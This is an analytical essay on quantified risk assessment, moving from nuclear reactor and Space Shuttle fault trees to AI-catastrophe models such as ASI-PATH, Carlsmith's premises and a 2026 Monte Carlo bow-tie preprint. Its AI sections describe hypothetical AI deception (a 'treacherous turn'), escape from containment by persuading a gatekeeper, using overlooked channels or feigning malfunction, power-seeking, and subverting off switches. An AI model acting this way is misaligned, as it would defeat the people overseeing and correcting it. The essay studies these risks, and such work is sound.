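Science Applications, a firm that had helped to quantify the original trees and had an obvious interest in the study's reputation, defended it in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. The firm argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and could not be more than 4 times too low. But it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were off by a factor of 13.

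The commission accepted the review. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, the commission supported wider use of PRA. It told its staff that they could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff also needed adequate data before estimating the absolute failure probability of any subsystem.

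### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misread their instruments. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut the pumps back, and about half of the core melted.

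In the terms of the 1975 study, the accident was a transient that became a small break, which human error then made much worse. Rasmussen's team had named all three as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation gave these risks too little attention. The fault tree analysis had identified the danger, but the regulator had not acted on it properly in the more than three years since the study was published.

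The match was not exact, because in the team's leading small-break sequences the emergency cooling failed either at the start or later, when the plant had to recirculate water. At Three Mile Island it worked until operators turned it down. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2 per cent, and at its upper bound about 11 per cent. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low for the plants of the 1970s, and a single accident is not enough to tell which.

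### Counting the melted cores

The record since then is longer but no easier to interpret, because the answer depends on what one counts. Comparisons usually include two later accidents. Chernobyl destroyed one reactor in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami in 2011.

| What one counts | Core melts | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | 1 | 4,500 | 1 in 4,500 |
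| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

All three rates are higher than one in 20,000, but they are not equally strong evidence against that estimate. At the predicted frequency, the chance of at least one melt in the American record is about 20 per cent, so a melt there is not very surprising. Worldwide, the expected number is one, which makes the chance of three or more accidents about 8 per cent and the chance of five or more melted reactors about 0.4 per cent. The last figure exaggerates the conflict because it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

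Defenders of the estimate can also object that Chernobyl doesn't belong in the comparison, because it was a Soviet graphite reactor and Rasmussen's team had studied two American water-cooled plants. The team thought it reasonable to extend its results to the first 100 American reactors, but warned against extending them to a thousand. The team also treated any melting as a complete meltdown, so Three Mile Island counts as one, although the reactor vessel held and little radioactivity escaped. Operators changed their plants after each accident, so an average over fifty years does not describe the reactors running today.

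Fukushima is harder to explain away, since its reactors were also water-cooled. The Reactor Safety Study considered tsunamis but treated the risk as negligible, on the grounds that designers of coastal plants must allow for the largest waves they can expect. The wave at Fukushima was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, so the assumption behind the low estimate did not hold at every plant.

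### Better data, near misses and reviewers

Analysts could improve their estimates without waiting for more meltdowns by studying thousands of smaller incidents. A precursor is an incident in which part of an accident sequence happens, such as a loss of outside power while one generator is broken. The analyst takes the event tree, treats the failures that occurred as certain, and calculates how likely the remaining failures were. The result measures how close the plant came to core damage.

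The first large study of this kind appeared in 1982. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, it screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 529 for detailed review, and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a core-damage probability of 100 per cent, and the Browns Ferry fire second. The study concluded that the 1975 probabilities had been too low. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the new estimates were 30 times too high. Precursors provided much more evidence than one meltdown did, but analysts still needed a model to estimate the part of each accident that had not happened.

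Analysts also stopped using two plants to represent all the others. The plant with the shared diesel generator, for example, would have a different weakest point from a neighbouring plant with its own. NUREG-1150, the commission's successor to the 1975 study, assessed five plants separately, and in the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted its own assessment. As reactors accumulated operating years, analysts could rely more on nuclear records and less on failure rates from chemical works.

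Peer review improved too, after Lewis and colleagues had called the earlier process defective. In June 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a special committee of American and foreign experts to examine the draft of NUREG-1150, because it planned to base policy on the results. The NRC also records a separate review of the draft under the American Nuclear Society. Rasmussen later observed that the new core-melt estimates agreed closely with those in his own earlier report, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. This agreement offers some reassurance about the arithmetic and the data, but it is weaker evidence about real accidents because both reports used the same kind of model and could share its omissions.

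The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that nuclear plant assessments assumed no damage from ageing, no reactor vessel failures, and fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed. It pointed out that embrittlement, the gradual weakening of steel under radiation, had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Rasmussen's team did include a small chance of vessel failure, and calculated that the probability would have to be about 100 times higher to matter. Someone who doubts that input can therefore dispute a specific number, which the 1957 poll of experts did not provide.

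### The Space Shuttle

NASA knew how to draw fault trees but did not use them to estimate probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study reports that in June 1975 NASA's administrator wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about Rasmussen's work. He called the method effective, but explained that NASA had too little data for any particular project to use the numerical part.

The problem with having no agreed number became clear after the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect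 to lose only one.

Feynman also described what nuclear analysts would call a precursor. Before a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed, hot gas had eroded the same kind of seal on earlier flights, in one case through a third of its radius. Managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence of a problem, not of a safety margin.

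NASA took up numerical risk assessment after the accident. A 1995 assessment put the risk at about 1 in 145 per flight. In 2003 foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had also struck Shuttles on earlier flights. By the time the fleet retired in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The probability of two or more losses would have been about 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was.

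Toward the end of the programme, NASA analysts used their latest model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk across the Shuttle's whole history. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and the large reductions came after the two accidents, when NASA fixed the problems they had exposed. By this estimate, even the engineers had understated the risk of the early flights by a factor of ten. Hindsight may have pushed the estimate too high, though. If the risk was 1 in 10 throughout, the Shuttle had about an 8 per cent chance of surviving the 24 flights it completed before the Challenger accident.

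## What does a fault tree for an AI catastrophe look like?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against a record like the Shuttle's 135 flights, so they depend heavily on whether the fault tree itself makes sense. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew one of the earliest detailed trees, ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

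The tree covers one kind of story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. The improved version improves itself again, and this "takeoff" ends in a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The top of the tree, written as an indented list, looks like this:

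- A superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe, which requires BOTH
  - the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which requires ALL of
    - a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, AND
    - someone creates a seed AI, AND
    - containment fails
  - the AI acts unsafely, which requires ALL of
    - human efforts to make its goals safe fail, AND
    - the AI does not make its own goals safe, AND
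    - nothing deters it

At this level there is a single minimal cut set of order six, so all six inputs to the AND gate must occur together. How much protection this gives depends on how unlikely those inputs are. Engineers cannot change whether a takeoff is possible. Bostrom also argues that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the last condition always holds and adds no protection.

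Barrett and Baum leave open what counts as a global catastrophe, except that they assume losing control of the world to a superintelligence is not one in itself. They acknowledge that people could reasonably disagree. Under their assumption, an AI ruling the world kindly would not count as the top event.

### Down the containment branch

Containment here means any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum write that it fails if limits on the takeoff fail OR containment of the superintelligence fails.

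The limits can fail in a "hard" takeoff, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, or in a "soft" one, which leaves time to react. Each kind of takeoff can come from more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software. Containment can fail because the developers never tried to contain the finished superintelligence, or because it escapes. It might persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, use a channel to the outside world that the designers overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody switches the containment off.

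The OR gate at the top of this branch seems to be a mistake. Barrett and Baum's next sentence says that an AI gains the advantage if it takes off AND nobody contains the result. That fits their definition better, because a contained superintelligence has not taken over anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook says that each input of an OR gate should be a narrower description of the event above it, but "the takeoff limits fail" is only one of two failures that must both occur before an AI can dominate the world. An analyst who kept the OR gate would treat the failure of the takeoff limits as enough for the AI to gain the advantage, even if the superintelligence were contained.

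### Modules, catch-alls and undecided gates

The branch on goal safety is larger. Some researchers wanted to prove mathematically, before anyone switched on the seed AI, that its goals would stay safe as it improved itself. Others wanted to train it with rewards and punishments during the takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. The branch also has an entry for any other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the engineers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during the takeoff.

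Barrett and Baum draw the five failures once, as a module, and reuse it under each of the three approaches. The drawing therefore represents 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom events. Each approach can fail in ten ways, so if all three must fail before the goals become unsafe, this part of the tree alone has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal cut sets. Barrett and Baum do not assign a probability to any of them.

Many levels of the tree also have a catch-all entry, such as "other seed AI" or "other failure". These entries make the tree formally complete, but to calculate a probability, an analyst has to estimate the chance of something nobody has described. Under an OR gate, a catch-all represents an unknown route to disaster, so it raises the total. Under an AND gate, it represents an unknown safeguard that must also fail, so an analyst could lower the total by giving it a value below 1, even though nobody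 has invented the safeguard.

In a second drawing of the goal-safety branch, Barrett and Baum labelled one gate "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type it should be. They sorted the safety measures into those that designers build into the seed AI and those that people take during the takeoff. If either set of measures is enough, both must fail before the goals become unsafe, and the gate is an AND. If the AI needs both sets, the failure of either one makes the goals unsafe, and the gate is an OR. For example, training an AI during its takeoff might only work if its designers had made it open to training beforehand.

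If each of the two sets of measures fails independently with probability 0.3, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. An OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, more than five times as much.

The tree has another undecided gate below this one, joining four measures that designers could build in: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and "other". If each of these four fails with probability 0.3, and so do the measures during takeoff, the results are:

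| Gate joining the four built-in measures | Gate joining built-in and takeoff measures | Probability that the goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.002 |
| OR | AND | 0.23 |
| AND | OR | 0.31 |
| OR | OR | 0.83 |

Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could give each combination a probability. Equal weights would produce an average of 0.34. But with a range this wide, finding out which gates are right would be more useful than refining the five probabilities. The choice of gate here depends on an unsolved research problem, whereas someone drawing a tree for fire pumps can look at the pipes to see whether one pump is enough.

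In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a simpler tree with an extra OR gate, because people could also build a superintelligence directly, without a self-improving seed. They expected to find no data for large parts of any such tree, and recommended structured interviews with experts. AI specialists would help decide the tree's structure, and specialists in technological forecasting would supply the numbers. Barrett and Baum warned against averaging the estimates of experts who disagree because they start from different assumptions, since the average hides the disagreement.

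### Numbers from a disagreement

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned probabilities to the six conditions in ASI-PATH (P₁ to P₆, in the order listed above) and multiplied them. They set P₁ (takeoff is possible), P₂ (someone creates a seed AI) and P₆ (nothing deters the AI) to 1. They based the other three on a published dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher. Neither man supplied probabilities, so the team chose values that seemed to follow from what each had written.

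The dispute over containment, P₃, is about deception. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks lying consistently is difficult, so an AI with bad goals would give itself away while people could still stop it. On P₄, Bostrom thinks giving an AI humanlike values is far harder than giving it some simple goal, while Goertzel thinks instilling humanlike values is difficult but manageable. On P₅, Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it already has, because a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel thinks highly intelligent minds may converge on shared values, though not necessarily ones people would like.

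Baum and colleagues then weighted the two positions by how convincing they found each argument:

| Condition | Value from Bostrom's view | Value from Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| P₄: human efforts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| P₅: the AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

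Multiplying the combined values gives a probability of catastrophe of about 0.25. Bostrom's values alone give 0.51, Goertzel's alone give 0.10, and weighting the two equally gives 0.26.

The team stressed that these figures were illustrative. They had spent little effort on them, expected to revise them, and thought some might be wrong by orders of magnitude. They suspected that 0.25 was too high, mainly because people might never create a seed AI. The figure is better read as the chance of catastrophe if someone creates one, a takeoff is possible, and nothing deters the resulting AI. The calculation also assumes that one of the two men is right on each point. The team conceded that if both could be wrong, the answer could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

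The exercise is more useful for locating the disagreement. Replacing Goertzel's values with Bostrom's multiplies the risk by 1.2 for containment, by 2.25 for human efforts at safe goals, and by 1.9 for the AI's own goals. On these inputs, the two should argue mostly about whether people can give an AI good goals, and very little about whether it could deceive them.

That last result comes from the team's assumption that the dispute about deception would change P₃ by only 0.1. They chose a small gap because noticing bad goals early is just one part of containment. They gave Goertzel's view of deception a weight of 0.9, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to fool people in this way. That reason is weaker now, but reversing the two weights would raise the total only from 0.25 to 0.29. Someone who thinks a deceptive AI would usually defeat containment would need to widen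 the gap between the two values of P₃ as well as change the weights.

### A safeguard that pushes both ways

Baum and colleagues also used the tree to examine confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Confinement should lower P₃, but an AI that has little contact with people may learn less about what they value, which would raise P₄. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation, even for the project's scientists, while Goertzel expects an AI to be safer if it interacts with many people as it develops.

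The best strength of confinement depends on how fast P₃ falls as P₄ rises, which the team did not estimate. If confinement lowered P₃ from 0.51 to 0.40, it would reduce the total risk as long as P₄, previously 0.55, stayed below 0.70. The team suggested that developers might keep P₄ down by having the confined AI learn from a large collection of human decisions and ethical writing. Importance measures would not capture this trade-off because they change one basic event at a time.

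Similar trade-offs arise between different top events. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers while making it easier for a few people to concentrate power. If each danger had its own tree, each tree would show only one side of this trade-off.

### Six premises and one long AND gate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did not draw a fault tree, but his argument works like one with a single AND gate. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By this he meant, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that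 the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
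| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises gives about 5 per cent. He called the number unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

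Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a seed AI or a sudden takeoff, and the power could pass to many AI systems instead of one. Its top event is also different, so the two probabilities are for different events. Carlsmith considers a permanent and unintended loss of human control very likely to be a catastrophe, whereas Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not catastrophic in itself.

The premises form a single cut set, so halving the probability of any one of them halves the total. Every premise has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, so this measure cannot help anyone decide which premise to work on. The calculation does not assume that the premises are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, as along a path through an event tree. The result is only as good as Carlsmith's estimates of those conditional probabilities, and critics have focused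 on those estimates.

### Do more stages make a disaster look less likely?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the estimate much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each stage a probability of around one half. Six such stages give a total probability of about 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, so the answer depends mostly on how many stages the author chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Soares gave the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and reached a very low probability.

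Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he knew his earlier answer and tried to keep the versions consistent.

Soares tried both versions himself and got 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six. He took this as a sign that the extra stages had lowered his answer. But the difference was only eight percentage points, and the gap between the two men was about 72, so most of their disagreement must have another cause.

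Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about the last of the three premises, that AI systems with the wrong goals, once in use, would disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave this 20 per cent and Soares 95 per cent. Soares doubted that an AI able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would stop short of killing everyone, and after watching the response to COVID-19 he expected governments to waste any warning they got. Carlsmith thought that an AI disaster with tens of millions of deaths could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. They would still disagree about this if either of them used more or fewer stages.

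The objection is strongest when one hidden fact affects several stages. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, each of six stages has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, and if they do not, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each stage therefore has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 per cent. The true chance that all six go wrong is about 27 per cent, because in half of all cases every stage is likely to go wrong. An assessor multiplying conditional probabilities would reach this figure only by using 50 per cent for the first stage, 82 per cent for the second and about 90 per cent for each of the others, and few people raise their estimates that steeply.

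Carlsmith agreed that such links matter, and in his replies to Soares he suggested making the hidden fact a separate premise. In Silver's case, that would have meant first asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. But Carlsmith thought some uncertainties in his argument were largely unrelated, such as when powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. He also objected that some claims do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the probabilities is right in that case, and treating the claim as one step would make it look more likely than it is.

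### Should the gate be an OR?

Soares also objected to the choice of gate. He sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and competently. With made-up probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. In a fault tree, the same argument has an OR gate under the catastrophe, and the absence of each requirement is a cut set of order one, so these moderate probabilities give a 77.5 per cent chance of disaster. The estimated risk therefore tends to be low when the AND gate is on the side of catastrophe and high when it is on the side of survival.

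Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence above 90 per cent within our lifetimes. He argued that avoiding it requires a workable strategy for deploying the technology, a technical solution for making it safe, and organisations that function well enough to use both.

A similar argument can apply lower in the tree. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several advantages that an AI capable of science and engineering could have over humans, such as speed and mathematical ability, and claims that any one of them would be enough to let it quickly outperform them. If so, a single premise in an argument like Carlsmith's could have an OR gate beneath it, and that would be a reason to give the premise a high probability.

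An OR gate needs as much justification as an AND gate. Carlsmith replied that none of the three requirements is strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If so, the lack of one requirement makes disaster more likely but isn't enough to cause it, and the OR gate overstates the risk.

Carlsmith accepted that his six premises leave out some routes. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He added a percentage point or two for these cases, and doubted that they made up half of the risk. In a fault tree, they would form a separate branch under an OR gate, where critics could dispute them directly.

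### Ten years later

Several assumptions in ASI-PATH now look dated. Barrett and Baum divided seed AIs into those of novel design and complete emulations of a human brain, with a catch-all for anything else. Brain emulation had its own branch, with steps for scanning a brain, translating the scan and running the simulation. Most of the AI systems people worry about today are large language models, which have no branch of their own. An analyst would have to put them under general-purpose AI of novel design or under one of the catch-alls.

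The tree's assumption of a single launch is also out of date. In the tree, designers launch a seed AI, and people may still be able to correct its goals during the takeoff. After that, Barrett and Baum assume that no human attempt to make the goals safe could succeed. AI companies now release one model after another to the public, connect many of them to the internet, and continue to adjust them between releases. Containment therefore now mainly means limiting what a model can do with the access it already has. Developers train models with feedback instead of proving mathematically before release that their goals are safe, which is closer to the approach that Barrett and Baum associated with Goertzel. The idea of self-improvement holds up better, since companies use their models to help develop the next ones, but people still take part in that process. The tree also has no branch for misuse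 by ordinary customers.

In 2021 Carlsmith gave a combined probability of 52 per cent to his first two premises, that people will be able to build capable, planning AI systems by 2070 and that they will have strong incentives to do so. A reader who now treats both as certain and keeps his other four numbers gets about a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 5.

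## How did one quantified AI tree get a narrow answer from uncertain inputs?

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026 without peer review, uses a fault tree with 23 uncertain inputs. It puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent. That interval is far narrower than Carlsmith's range of about 1 to 40 per cent, which he got by trying low and high values for his six premises. A tree with so many more uncertain inputs might be expected to give a wider range than his.

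They drew a bow-tie diagram with loss of control in the middle, then turned the left half into a fault tree and the right half into an event tree. As far as they knew, nobody had published a fully quantified assessment of this kind before.

### Six threats and 17 barriers

In the fault tree, humans lose control if any one of six threats arises and every preventive barrier against it fails. Among the terms it uses, a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Deceptive alignment means an AI only appears to share its developers' goals. Compute controls limit the chips and the scale of training that developers can use. Alignment techniques are ways of keeping an AI on task, and the ones here should still work when it becomes much more capable.

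The table gives the most likely values from the preprint's Appendix B. The last column multiplies each threat by its barriers.

| Threat | Probability (range) | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% (10–20) | Containment 0.6, compute controls 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% (12–25) | Safety testing and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.4 | 2.0% |
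| Deceptive alignment | 20% (15–30) | Corrigibility training 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility | 12% (8–18) | Oversight protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off switches | 14% (10–20) | Hardware failsafe 0.65, spare kill switches 0.6, compute controls 0.4 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% (5–15) | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.5% |

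For recursive self-improvement, the calculation is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0162, or 1.6 per cent. In the appendix, each barrier has a range extending 0.1 either side of the value shown. The authors describe the preventive barriers as typically failing 30 to 80 per cent of the time, so none of them is reliable.

Every input has a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. The six paths add up to 12.4 per cent. The mean is slightly higher, at about 12.9 per cent, because four of the threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it. This mean is close enough to the published 12.8 per cent to confirm how the model works.

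Simple addition treats the threats as mutually exclusive. If they were independent instead, the total would be about 12.2 per cent, so the arithmetic error is small. But the rows may not describe separate threats. An AI that seeks power might also deceive its developers and disable its off switch, and the tree would then count one dangerous AI three times.

### Why the interval is so narrow

The tree gives 4.3 per cent if every input takes its lowest value and 30 per cent if every input takes its highest. The published interval covers only a small part of that range because of how the authors sampled the inputs.

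The analysis used 1,000 Monte Carlo runs, each of which drew all 23 inputs independently. High values for some threats usually came with low values for others, so the errors partly cancelled when the paths were added up.

The 90 per cent interval for a single typical path extends about a third of the path's mean in each direction. Suppose there are six paths of equal size, each with a typical error of *e*. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is √6 × *e*, or about 2.4*e*. If all six paths are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, it is 6*e*. With errors shared in this way, the published interval would be √6 times as wide, growing from 3.1 to about 7.6 percentage points and running from roughly 9 to 17 per cent.

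(The published interval is also a little narrower than the appendix implies. With independent draws, the listed ranges should give about 11.1 to 14.8 per cent, and the gap is too large to be chance variation between runs.)

The estimates for the different paths are likely to be wrong in the same direction, because the appendix relies on the same few sources for most of the threats, including Carlsmith's report and a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. If those sources predict that powerful AI will arrive later than it actually does, most of the threat probabilities are probably too low.

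The preprint contains a test of this, run for another purpose. Moving all six threat probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raised the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. Those figures are outer limits, so they are not directly comparable with a 90 per cent interval. But the test varied only six of the 23 inputs and still produced a range three times as wide as the published interval.

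More runs would not have helped, because 1,000 runs already estimated the mean very precisely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty gives the standard error of a simulated mean as the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs, which for this model is about 0.03 percentage points. That precision is no evidence that the input distributions are right.

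The same guidance covers estimates that share a source, a problem engineers call state-of-knowledge correlation. If an analyst estimated the failure rates of several pumps from the same records, each run should use the same draw for all the pumps. According to the guidance, ignoring the correlation makes both the mean and the uncertainty too low.

Independent draws do not always produce a narrow answer. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, also treated his inputs as independent, but he drew them from people's answers to a chain of questions much like Carlsmith's premises and multiplied them. The risk was below 1 per cent in about a third of the simulated cases and above 35 per cent in about 8 per cent of them. Some respondents gave answers close to zero, and one such answer makes the whole product close to zero. In the bow-tie study, the ranges were much narrower and the last step was a sum.

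### The same barrier, drawn three times

The fault tree has 17 barrier entries but only 11 different barriers. Alignment techniques and compute controls each appear in three paths, and monitoring and international governance each appear in two. The simulation draws a failure probability for each entry separately, so in a single run alignment techniques might fail 37 per cent of the time against self-improvement and 53 per cent of the time against deception.

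The appendix gives alignment techniques the same range in all three places, with almost the same justification. If that range is wrong in one path, it is probably wrong in the other two, although a technique may work better against one threat than another.

Using one draw per run for each repeated barrier would widen the interval by about a fifth, a much smaller effect than that of moving the threats together. The mean would stay at 12.9 per cent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are linked. Uncertainty shared *between* paths therefore affects the width of the interval but not the central estimate.

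### Barriers that fail together

Links between barriers *within* a path are more serious because the model multiplies their failure probabilities. For deceptive alignment, the probability that all three barriers fail is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.135 if they are independent. But an AI that can fool its developers during corrigibility training might well fool the people monitoring it too.

At the other extreme, the weaker barriers might fail every time the most reliable one does. The probability that all three fail would then be 0.45, and the path's probability would rise from 2.7 to 9 per cent. Applying the same assumption to every path raises the total from about 13 to 39 per cent, without changing any of the 23 inputs. Neither complete dependence nor complete independence is realistic, and the preprint contains no evidence about how dependent the barriers are.

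*What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, makes the same objection to another model with several layers of protection. Adding layers makes disaster less likely if their weaknesses are independent. If one layer disappears whenever another does, a model may assume four layers when there are effectively only two.

The commission's guidance treats correlated estimates and common-cause failures as separate problems, and warns that accounting for one does not account for the other. If the same optimism affected every input in a path, the estimates would be correlated, but the barriers could still fail independently. Fully correlating the estimates for the recursive self-improvement path would raise its mean only from 1.62 to 1.71 per cent.

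The authors state that they assume the barriers are independent and the threats are separate, call their estimates subjective, and admit that the model may underestimate correlated failures. They defend the narrow interval as a sign of "robustness in the model's outputs under the given assumptions". That fairly describes what the simulation measured, but a policymaker who reads "11.3 to 14.4 per cent" will probably take it as the range that contains the true risk.

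The slightly longer upper tail of their results comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from the lopsided ranges of four of the threats. They also suggest that the tail reflects the possibility of correlated failures, but it can't, because the simulation contains none.

Most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, though the assumption is "rarely justified", according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. The 23 inputs in this tree have 253 such pairs. Nobody has the evidence to estimate that many correlations, and Jackson and colleagues warn that adding them can introduce so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of including them. It would take less work to link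 a few groups of inputs, such as the threats or the repeated barriers, and publish the wider intervals next to the narrow one.

### A severity of 1.85

The right half of the bow-tie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, each with two or three barriers meant to limit the damage. The authors scored the severity of each consequence between 7 and 10. They report an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which they describe as conditional on loss of control, and conclude that mitigation is effective in most scenarios.

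Their formula does not support this reading. For each consequence, it multiplies the probability of loss of control by the failure probabilities of the barriers and the severity score. For human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction, this is 0.128 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5 × 10, or about 0.29. The six consequences add up to about 1.8, close to the published 1.85. The published figure therefore already includes the 87 per cent chance that people keep control, which is the main reason it is low.

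Dividing the figure by 0.128 makes it conditional on loss of control. The result is about 14, which exceeds the maximum of a ten-point scale because the formula adds the scores of consequences that can occur together. The total is therefore not an average severity.

The same inputs are much less reassuring about mitigation. If humans lose control, an average of 1.6 of the six consequences follow. If the consequences are independent, the chance of at least one is about 85 per cent.

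The interval around the severity is suspicious too. It runs from 1.75 to 1.96, a width of 11 per cent of the median, compared with 24 per cent for loss of control. Multiplying an uncertain probability by other, independent uncertain numbers should increase the relative spread. The simulation seems to have used a fixed probability of loss of control at this step.

### Which inputs matter

A model with an unreliable total can still help set priorities. When groups of inputs were moved to the ends of their ranges, the six threats changed the total most. Alignment techniques came second, moving the total between 11.5 and 14.1 per cent, followed by governance and off switches, and then access control.

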